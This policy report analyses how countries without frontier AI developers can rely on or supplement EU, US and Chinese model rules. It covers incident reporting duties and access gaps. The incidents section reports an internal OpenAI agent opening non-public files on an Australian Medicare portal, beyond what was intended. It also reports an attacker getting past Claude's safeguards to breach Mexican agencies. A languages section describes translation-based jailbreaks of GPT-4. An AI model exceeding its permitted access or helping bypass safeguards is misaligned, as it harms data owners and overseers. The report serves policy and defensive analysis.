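Users are spread much more widely than developers. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The figure was 24.7 per cent in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Together, the three numbers imply where the users live. If *s* is the North's share of working-age people:

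24.7*s* + 14.1(1 − *s*) = 16.3, so *s* ≈ 0.21

South's share of users ≈ 0.79 × 14.1 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 68%

By one estimate, people in the Global South are less likely than people in the Global North to use generative AI but make up about two-thirds of its users. The estimate is an imperfect measure of frontier model use in developing countries because it appears to count China in the South and covers any generative AI product, including many that run on small models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

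Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold in SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and to tricks that bypass safeguards than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. African users may therefore rely more than Americans do on models that the law does not cover.

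### What a local duty could still achieve

The concentration of developers weakens the case for model-level duties in most developing countries. If a Peruvian agency required safety tests, the requirement would apply to perhaps a dozen foreign companies, none of which needs Peru's land, electricity or chips. The agency could only estimate whether a model had crossed a compute threshold, and any order about an open-weight model would probably come after people had already downloaded it.

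The same concentration, however, makes the duty easy to administer. A small agency could write to all dozen companies, and the best of them already run the tests, so it would be asking for results that exist. A company that refused would have to explain why to its customers. India would have some leverage because companies would not want to lose 100 million weekly users, while Peru would do better to ask together with its neighbours.

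A duty to report new capabilities at release can help until open-weight models catch up. If the developer of a closed model had to tell Peru about a new cyber capability at release, and an open-weight equivalent followed four to seven months later, the country's banks and power companies would have that long to repair their systems. Without the notice, they might first learn of the capability from an attack.

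## Whether rules made elsewhere protect countries without their own

Peru may not need its own rules for model developers if other governments' rules already protect Peruvians. The case for relying on those rules is fairly strong, because a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, and a safeguard trained into the model works for every customer. Peru's government, like all but a few, also cannot compel developers to do this work.

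Suppose the developer of the example model sells $2 million of access a year in a small country and keeps 15 per cent of that as profit:

2,000,000 × 0.15 = $300,000

If the country required its own version of the $500,000 capability test, the developer would have to spend more than a year and a half of its local profit on it and would probably leave. The EU can impose the same cost because no large developer wants to leave the European market.

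Regulators in poorer countries also have little spare capacity. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) describe a Bangladeshi policy that proposes seven new regulatory bodies. They expect its data authority to start with about a dozen officials from an existing government division, most of them with no background in machine learning. Rwanda's AI policy needed $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 per cent of that, by 2023. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, do not include rules for foreign model developers in their recommendations, which are to fund one regulator properly, train officials, connect government databases and begin with two or three sectors.

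### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to influence how others build models. He expects any developer that finds an EU rule too burdensome to enlist the US government against it. He also doubts that the EU's transparency rules add enough to California's to justify the effort. In his view, rules that reach across borders work best when technocrats can write them with little public attention, as with the EU's data protection law. He thinks AI now gets too much attention for that, and that a government that tries anyway uses up leverage it needs for other purposes.

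He thinks these countries should prepare for misuse instead. Criminals may target rich populations whose governments have been slow to respond to AI, so he favours funding technologies that defend against AI-enabled attacks. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

The middle powers Leicht writes about are mostly advanced economies. His point about leverage applies even more strongly to Kenya or Peru, which have less leverage than France, and his advice on spending is harder for them to follow. Leicht accepts in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that low- and middle-income countries face a harder task in many ways.

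Leicht's argument also undermines the idea that poorer countries can safely rely on EU rules. If the EU would back down under American pressure, its rules offer little protection to Peru or to Europe. Leicht proposes building defences, but a government needs to know what new models can do before it can decide which defences to buy. Model-level rules are one way to get that information.

### What the EU can demand from a developer

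The EU's rules would clearly cover the example model if its developer sold access in Europe, because its training compute is above 10^25 operations. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

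For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is €300 million. Treating euros and dollars as roughly equal, the chance of a maximum fine at which the $500,000 test pays for itself is:

500,000 ÷ 300,000,000 ≈ 0.17%, or about one in 600

Kenya's maximum fine is less than the cost of the test, so a developer could save money by skipping the test and paying the fine. The EU can impose larger fines, so it can influence a developer that Kenya cannot, even if the EU rarely fines anyone.

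*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1 per cent for a developer that withholds information or blocks an evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (Future of Life Institute) gives 3 per cent for the same breaches, which matches Article 101 of the Act. The 1 per cent figure appears in Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

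Christoph describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence of steps. The office can first request documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts and access to source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

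Suppose the AI Office learns of the pathogen result and the developer agrees to remove the dangerous material from its training data and retrain the model. The bank in Nairobi then gets the safer model too, unless the developer keeps selling the old one there. But if the Commission orders a withdrawal, the order covers only the EU market, and the developer could go on selling the same model in Nairobi. Withdrawal, the EU's most drastic remedy, may therefore do less for Kenyans than a milder remedy that changes the model.

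### What the Code of Practice adds

Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to setting criteria in advance for which systemic risks they will accept, and to using those criteria to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using a model. Articles 51 to 55 of the Act do not explicitly require such a decision. A signatory that judged the pathogen risk unacceptable would have to reduce it or withhold the model, although the developer makes the initial judgment itself.

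According to The Next Web, the Commission's guidance lists four risks for developers to examine: AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation. Countries outside Europe face these risks too. Signatories also commit to protecting their models against theft, which helps every country because a thief could use a stolen model anywhere.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* highlights two other commitments. Models must be tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as the developer's own staff, and companies must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on each model. An official in Lima can read these summaries for free, but they describe the results and safeguards only in broad terms. A summary might show that the developer tested for biological risk without showing how much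 the model helped a novice.

According to Christoph, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has not. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that companies that have not signed are still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way. The Commission has said it will send non-signatories more requests for information.

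How much protection this gives depends on the AI Office, which is small. Chowdhury and Das put its staff at around 140. Christoph writes that the unit responsible for models with systemic risk is small, and cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has said it will continue to rely mainly on technical dialogue with companies and use its formal powers when dialogue fails. Private dialogue may fix a problem faster than litigation, but a government outside the EU would not know the problem had existed.

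Older models are another gap in the protection that EU rules give other countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Until then, a Kenyan firm that still runs its product on an older, cheaper model will get little benefit from the rules.

The Commission's record with large online platforms is somewhat encouraging. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he says platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. The AI Office has fewer staff and less experience than the team that enforced that law, so developers may not react the same way.

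### American and Chinese rules

The American and Chinese rules matter because most leading developers have to answer to one government or the other at home.

| Rules | Do they cover the example model? | Who receives reports? | What can a foreign government learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if sold in the EU | The AI Office and, where appropriate, authorities in member states | Published summaries; confidential material only by agreement |
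| California's SB 53 | No, it is below 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Published safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, for the same reason | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Published safety frameworks |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Only if offered to the public in mainland China | The national cyberspace regulator | Little beyond public lists of registered services |
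| White House accord of September 2026 | Only if its developer signed | No public authority with power to enforce it | Nothing guaranteed |

SB 53 protects people abroad to some extent. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The victims do not have to be Californian. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing such risks and follow it. If that leads the developer to make a model safer, customers in Nigeria will usually benefit too.

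The $1 billion damage threshold suits California better than it suits a poor country. It equals about 7 per cent of Rwanda's annual output of roughly $14 billion, but only about 0.02 per cent of California's roughly $4 trillion. A cyberattack that cost Rwanda $400 million would be a national disaster but would still fall short of the law's thresholds unless it also killed or injured enough people.

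California's emergency office can share what it learns with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours. That authority might sometimes be a foreign police force, though the law does not specify this.

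New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and has the same limits in protecting people abroad. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier developers. State governments can set standards that benefit foreigners, but they are an unlikely source of warnings for Kenya because the US Constitution leaves foreign relations largely to the federal government.

The United States has the diplomatic channels but fewer binding rules for developers. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so neither a Kenyan ministry nor an American court could rely on it in a dispute. Leicht also describes an executive order that gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release,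 which American agencies can use to prepare while other governments wait.

China's rules are a poor substitute for local law in the countries that use Chinese models most. The 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that sold a model only to African customers would fall outside them. Most Chinese developers also serve the home market and must pass its security assessment, which concentrates on content that Chinese law forbids. African users of DeepSeek may therefore get a model that has passed a test of political content, but have no assurance about its capabilities in biology.

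### Christoph and Iradukunda on whether EU rules travel

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because it is cheaper than keeping separate practices for different markets. This is known as the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought it particularly likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They wrote before the EU added its duties for general-purpose models.

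In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph doubts that AI will follow the pattern of data protection. The EU's data protection law, he writes, made companies rebuild the systems that store data and record consent, and keeping a weaker system for other countries then made no economic sense. With AI, the trained model can stay the same everywhere while the documents around it change. A developer can give its European customers a full risk assessment and give a Kenyan bank only what Kenyan law requires. Producing two sets of documents costs little because the expensive part, the model, already exists.

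Iradukunda (2025), writing for the ILINA Program, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the Code of Practice is a global baseline for the companies that sign it. She argues that because all the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, a signatory would have to customise its models to give other markets less protection, which would be costly.

The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where rules on reducing risk may eventually force developers to change the model itself. He thinks the EU could shape practice for these models if it specifies its requirements early enough. Leicht, who does not defend the EU's approach, also accepts that developers cannot feasibly build wholly separate products for different markets. All three therefore expect a change to the model itself to reach other countries, but they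 differ on how much the EU will make developers change.

Whether foreign rules would protect countries without their own from the example model depends on how the developer fixes the problem. If it removes material on pathogens from the training data, offering an unfiltered version in those countries would mean another full training run or keeping the old model on sale. The developer has no obvious reason to pay for another run. If it trains the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, a second version would be cheaper to make, but the developer would still have to test and maintain both.

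A filter that runs on the developer's servers is different, because the developer could switch it off by country. If the filter adds 5 per cent to the cost of running the model, and serving a small country costs $1 million a year, switching it off there would save $50,000. Few companies would risk a scandal to save that much, but a developer might switch the filter off after customers complained that it blocked legitimate work. Iradukunda's argument is weakest here, because a filter can satisfy a rule about a model's risks in Europe without changing the model.

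A developer could also sell a model everywhere except Europe. Meta did something close to this in 2024, when the licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. People elsewhere could use the models, and no European authority had a reason to examine them.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) finds that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which governments try their own versions of a rule and learn from one another's results. The seven countries' laws and bills fit this description fairly well, since several borrowed only parts of the Act and changed them.

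### Languages and access

The same model can be less safe in some countries than in others. Developers do much of their safety training in English and a few other widely used languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated harmful requests into less common languages, including Zulu and Guarani. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with under 1 per cent for the original English. This shows that testing in English can miss a large weakness in a model's safeguards, though the figure is little guide to current systems because GPT-4 is now old and developers have worked on the problem since.

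Anyone with a translation tool can exploit such a weakness, so it endangers more than Zulu speakers. But regulators in Brussels and Sacramento have little reason to look for it. The Act concerns risks at Union level, and none of its articles requires tests in Zulu, Swahili or Quechua. The Global Center on AI Governance says the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments aim to produce more evidence on safety and on testing benchmarks in the Global South, and it wants stronger implementation. The commitments could help close the gap if companies test their current models in these languages and publish the results.

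Access to the most capable models also differs by country. Leicht reports that Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026 to selected organisations, which included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to widen access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. He says a few American firms had a two-month head start by late May. The Trump administration later used its export-control powers in a dispute over cybersecurity, which effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5.

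Restricting access to a model can protect people abroad by keeping it from criminals, but it also prevents a bank in Lima from using the model to find weaknesses in its own software. Suppose an open-weight model with similar abilities appears four to seven months after the original. If the bank gets access to the original after two months, it has two to five months to repair its systems. An American bank among the first given access would have the full four to seven months.

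Model-level rules in Peru would not force Anthropic or the US government to grant access, but a duty to report new capabilities would at least let officials warn the bank.

### Recognising foreign evaluations

Foreign rules probably give people in developing countries substantial protection when the danger comes from the model itself and the EU acts on it. They do much less to inform those countries' governments or to get models tested for local conditions. A country can address some of these gaps without creating its own equivalent of the EU's AI Office.

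One provision could require any developer that files a safety report with a listed foreign authority to give the local regulator the same report, or a version without the most dangerous details. The developer would not have to repeat any tests. If sending the report cost $10,000, the developer would keep most of the $300,000 profit in the earlier example and have little reason to leave. The country would not need its own compute threshold, because it would rely on the foreign authority to decide which models are covered.

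According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), a company preparing its first model report under the code can write one that suits only Europe or one that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept. If several developing countries agreed to accept the second kind, companies would have more reason to write it. The World Internet Conference likewise calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence.

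African governments would have few local evaluations to rely on. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (September 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. Kenya nevertheless helped set up the international network of such institutes in 2024, alongside the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Christoph writes that the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. Kenya could use its membership to ask for reports that a small regulator can understand.

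A country that recognizes another authority's work also adopts that authority's blind spots and delays. Okolo and Raji describe how frameworks such as the EU Act gain influence even though most Global Majority countries did not help write them. If the EU postponed the Act's duties, a country whose law relied on EU filings would also stop receiving reports. Listing several authorities in the law would reduce this risk.

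A small local test could cover part of what foreign evaluations leave out. Suppose a regulator sends a model 200 dangerous requests in each of three local languages, and a fluent speaker takes five minutes to judge each answer:

200 × 3 × 5 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours

That is less than two weeks' work for one person. The test would check only whether the model refuses, so the speaker would not need to know whether its instructions for making a pathogen are correct. Officials would have to store any harmful answers securely. Repeating some requests from an account in Europe would also show whether the developer applies the same safeguards in both places, which is directly relevant to the dispute between Christoph and Iradukunda.

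### Procurement conditions

A ministry that buys access to a model can ask for more than a regulator can, because it is paying the developer. It could require the developer to supply its published safety summaries, give notice of major changes and provide the same safeguards it offers European customers. If the developer broke these terms, the ministry could withhold payment instead of having to enforce a fine against a company with no office in the country.

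The last of those conditions is probably the most useful, because it covers filters that a developer can switch on or off by country. It would apply only to the ministry's own accounts, but a developer may find it easier to keep the filters on for the whole country than for one customer alone.

A government's contract does not protect people who use the same model through another supplier. A poor country's ministries may also buy too little to interest a large developer, but several governments could agree on the same terms and negotiate together. Governments also need to manage conflicts of interest, because a company that helps write a country's policy will probably not suggest strict conditions on its own sales. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that the strategy followed a Google report's recommendation to adopt cloud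 services first.

### Sharing information with the EU AI Office

Article 78 of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in countries that have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The article does not entitle those countries to any information, and a country that cannot legally protect developers' secrets cannot receive them under it.

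The local provision could therefore be short. It would name one office as the contact point, allow it to receive confidential material from abroad, exempt that material from freedom-of-information requests and punish officials who leak it. Vietnam's law, which already protects source code that inspectors obtain, would be a starting point. The exemption should be narrow, because a broad one could let officials hide their own failures.

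ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* describes a joint ministerial statement from May 2025 in which the EU and the African Union committed to aligning their AI governance frameworks. ECDPM says the two still need a concrete roadmap with milestones. That roadmap could include an agreement on confidential information, a modest step that would not require them to settle their larger differences over regulation.

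The AI Office's small staff may limit what it can share. American developers might also object to their test results going to dozens of governments, some with poor security, and that objection would be reasonable for details that could help someone build a weapon. Kenya's power companies could start checking their control systems without those details if they were warned that a new model can attack a certain kind of system.

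### A legal basis for a future treaty

Leicht sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and he thinks advocates of a treaty should explain how one could happen. According to Schwab and colleagues, researchers at Chatham House think meaningful global coordination becomes feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If so, the opportunity could be brief and come with little warning.

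A country could prepare by passing a clause that lets ministers issue regulations to carry out any treaty on advanced AI that the country ratifies. The clause could allow them to name a responsible authority, request information from developers and stop local companies from supplying a banned model. It would have no effect, and impose no costs on local firms, until a treaty existed.

How much time a treaty would save depends on each country's constitution. In Nigeria, a treaty has the force of law only once the National Assembly enacts it, and the slow progress of the current AI bill suggests this could take years. In Kenya, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without a separate act, but Kenya would still have to create offences and give an agency the power to investigate them.

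Legislators have good reason to be wary of giving ministers such powers in advance. They could limit the clause to treaties the legislature has approved and require a vote on each regulation.

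## Three incidents in countries that host no frontier developer

Three events reported in 2026 show what model-level rules could have done for countries that depend on foreign developers. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, over sexualised images of real people. In February, researchers reported that an attacker had used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government bodies. In September, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health portal. Australia is a rich country, but it is included because it also hosts no frontier developer and because documents tabled in its parliament give an unusually good record of who knew what and when.

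None of the three came close to a catastrophe, so they say more about how reporting and testing work than about the worst case.

### The four elements of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues break a duty to report serious incidents into four elements:

- the addressee, which is the body that must receive the report;
- the trigger, which is the event that activates the duty;
- the deadline for reporting;
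- the consequence of failing to report.

They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any of these is missing. Suppose a law says only that developers must report serious AI incidents, and the developer of the example model finds that a customer has obtained instructions for the pathogen. The developer doesn't know which ministry to write to, whether instructions that nobody has used count as an incident, or how long it may investigate first. It also faces no penalty for not reporting.

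Most existing provisions have gaps of this kind. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. Only six set a fixed period, and 19 state no consequence for non-compliance. Three set a period and state a consequence, two in EU law and one in the Brazilian courts' 72-hour rule. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. EU law covers France and Germany, but no duty applies in Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates.

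Outside the EU, the team found no provider that was already legally required to report serious AI incidents. The sample did not include Vietnam, where Article 12 of the AI law imposes such a requirement.

Schwab and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can breach a reporting duty that has no stated deadline. This seems too strict. The EU's Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and a regulator could reasonably argue that a month of silence was an undue delay. A deadline in hours would spare the regulator from having to argue this, which matters more to a small office than to the European Commission.

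They also treat the absence of penalties as a defect, but India left penalties out on purpose. Its guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents in which reports carry no threat of penalty. The aim is to encourage companies to disclose more by giving them less to fear. A law could keep most of that benefit by penalizing companies that fail to report incidents and being lenient with those that report promptly.

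### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed the next day, according to an Associated Press report in The Japan News, *Malaysia and Indonesia Become the First Countries to Block Musk’s Grok* (2026). Both governments cited privacy, image rights and obscene content, and neither cited a rule about AI models. An Indonesian official said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images made from photos of Indonesian residents.

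Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI earlier that month. According to The Business Times' *Musk's Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images*, the regulator judged their replies inadequate and said it would keep Grok blocked until effective safeguards were in place.

xAI made its first change on Friday 9 January, the day before the first block, so the blocks cannot have caused it. The company limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The limit had large holes. Harvey (2026), in *Musk’s Grok blocked by Indonesia, Malaysia over sexualized images in world first*, reported that other users could still ask Grok to edit images in the X app and could generate them free of charge through Grok's own app and website. When the Associated Press and CNN asked xAI for comment, both received the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

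X announced stronger measures on 14 January. It said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide, and would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access later in January, and Indonesia did so with conditions at the start of February.

It is hard to say how much of this the two blocks achieved, because other governments were pressing xAI at the same time. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's qualifying global revenue. The blocks cut xAI off from users in two large markets, but the threat of a British fine was probably at least as important.

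The case shows that a country without a frontier developer can use access to its market as leverage, but Indonesia did so only after the harm had occurred. The non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and over half of the images of people showed them in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. Indonesia blocked Grok nine days after that period ended. With sexual images, a late block still protects people who would have been targeted later. If the example model had helped someone release a pathogen, a block that late would have done very little.

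### Claude and the Mexican agencies

Most of what is known about the Mexican case comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up that published its research on 25 February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026), Gambit said an unknown person had used Claude to attack government networks and stolen 150 gigabytes of data. The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the number of taxpayer records cannot be the number of people affected.

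Gambit listed the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility as victims. It first described about a month of activity that began in December. In a later report, covered in TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies*, Gambit counted nine agencies, dated the activity from late December to mid-February, and said that the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

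Anthropic confirmed part of this. A representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, although Claude refused some requests during the campaign.

Several of the Mexican bodies denied being breached. The federal tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government said that only federal networks had been affected, which contradicts the tax authority's account. Monterrey's water utility reported no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but Gambit's later dates place most of the campaign after that period.

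An intruder who signs in with a real employee's credentials can go undetected in logs, so the tax authority's check does not rule out a breach. Gambit sells security services and benefits from a striking discovery. Anthropic confirmed that its accounts were misused, but not what data left Mexican servers. The misuse of Claude is therefore well supported, but the size of the theft and which agencies lost data remain in dispute. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether those were connected to this case.

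It is also not publicly known whether Anthropic warned the agencies before Gambit published. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies from December 2025 to August 2026, that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" and considers itself responsible for disclosing malicious misuse. This is better than silence, but Anthropic decides when sharing is appropriate.

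### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

The Australian facts are the least disputed, because the government and OpenAI agree on most of them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It gained access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States) and retrieved both public and non-public data.

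OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and the Australian AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

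OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). It added that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the portal was one of at least four Australian government websites involved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

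No Australian rule clearly required OpenAI to notify anyone of the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law on it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report. Australia's Cyber Security Act has a 72-hour reporting rule, but Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, describes it as covering ransom payments. The rule binds organisations that pay an attacker, and OpenAI was not the victim of this intrusion.

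Schwab and colleagues point out that a reporting channel borrowed from another field generally still responds only to the events it was designed for. An AI incident that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not require a report, however worrying the behaviour behind it. The Medicare incident was of this kind, according to OpenAI.

The Australian government responded on 10 November by accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. His government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

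### The three events under each law

Under any one law, the addressee, deadline and consequence are the same for all three incidents, so only the trigger has to be checked for each one. The table is drawn up as if each country had its own copy of Vietnam's Article 12, which took effect only in March 2026.

| | Law then in force in the country | A copy of Vietnam's Article 12 | The EU's Article 55 |
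|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | No known duty on the developer | The country's own authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, member states |
| Deadline | None | Prompt, with no fixed period | Without undue delay |
| Consequence of silence | None | Left to later decrees | Fines, since 2 August 2026 |
| Does Grok trigger it? | No | Probably | Probably, through harm to people in Europe |
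| Does the Mexican theft trigger it? | No | Yes, if the breaches happened | Doubtful |
| Does the Medicare access trigger it? | No; OpenAI reported voluntarily | Arguable | Probably not |

Article 12's trigger fits the incidents best because it covers events that pose a risk of significant harm, including to cybersecurity. An attack on a tax authority's network clearly qualifies, but the Medicare access is less certain to. OpenAI could argue that opening program files and statistics on one portal posed no risk of significant harm. The government could answer that the agent also created a file on its server, so it might have done much worse.

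A copy of Article 12 would also leave doubt about whether the law applied, because it would cover foreign companies only for AI activities in the country. OpenAI's public products would probably count as such activities, but the agent was an internal system that nobody had supplied to Australians. The broader wording of Vietnam's October drafts would have handled this much better.

Article 55 is stronger on consequences but weaker on nearly everything else that matters to these four countries. It requires actual harm of a listed kind. One listed harm is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but these are obligations under EU law, so the theft of Mexican voter records would not obviously count. The Medicare access seems to fit no item on the list. The agent also ran on a model that had not reached the market, and the Act's duties for such models are uncertain.

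The EU's Code of Practice addresses near misses, but according to Schwab and colleagues, a provider has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the incident materially undermines its case for the model's safety. The provider therefore decides whether a report is due, even though the report would embarrass it.

### What faster reports would have changed

Reporting would have helped most in Australia, where the delays are known to the day.

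| Stage | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | A duty to monitor agents |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | A fixed deadline |
| From the email to a member of staff reading it | About a day and a half | A channel that staff watch constantly |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office and security officials | Nine days | A named addressee with a duty to pass reports on |

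With a 72-hour deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the incident, the saving would have been:

29 − 3 = 26 days

That is nearly a third of the 83 days between the access and the email. The gain is practical as well as political, because the agent had found a weakness in a government server, and anyone else who found it could have used it too until Services Australia confirmed it in September.

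Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. A deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that part, and it may give a company a reason to look less carefully, since reviewing old runs can only create new duties to report. To avoid this, the law would need to require developers to check what their agents do on outside networks. If OpenAI had reviewed this activity weekly and reported the incident within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would have heard within about ten days.

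Where companies report AI incidents also deserves more attention than it usually gets. OpenAI's message sat unread for a day and a half because it went to an inbox for tips from the public, then took more than a week to reach the people who coordinate a national response. A country such as Kenya or Peru could fix this at little cost, and without imposing a new duty on anyone, by publishing one address for AI incidents and staffing it.

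In Mexico, the benefit would have depended on when Anthropic noticed the misuse, which is not public. Suppose it had noticed two weeks into a seven-week campaign and reported within three days:

49 − 14 − 3 = 32 days

The agencies would have had more than a month of the campaign left to change passwords and shut the attacker out. But if Anthropic learned of the attack only from Gambit, a duty to report would have added almost nothing, since Gambit could have told the agencies itself.

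The attacker also used GPT-4.1, so a ban by Anthropic would not have stopped them from continuing with another company's model. Each company could see only its own part of the campaign. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different developers. A Mexican office that received reports from both companies might have recognised that their suspicious customers were the same attacker.

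Regulators would have learned almost nothing new from an incident report about Grok, because users were posting the images in public. Malaysia's regulator was already writing to xAI within days of the new year. It lacked a satisfactory answer from the company, and a duty to report incidents would not have provided one.

### What testing and containment could have prevented

The Grok case is the clearest argument for testing before release. xAI could have checked in an afternoon whether the model would undress a real person in a photo. It may well have known already, since it had added a "spicy" mode for adult content to its image generator in 2025. A duty to test would therefore not have been enough. The law would also have had to forbid release until the tool refused such requests, or at least let a regulator forbid it.

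Testing would have helped less in Mexico. Claude had safeguards, which worked some of the time. A more demanding test might have exposed the weakness the attacker found, but no test covers every approach a determined person will try over several weeks. Anthropic said it feeds examples of misuse back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6 includes probes that can disrupt such misuse. Better security at the agencies would have helped at least as much, and would not have required a model-level law.

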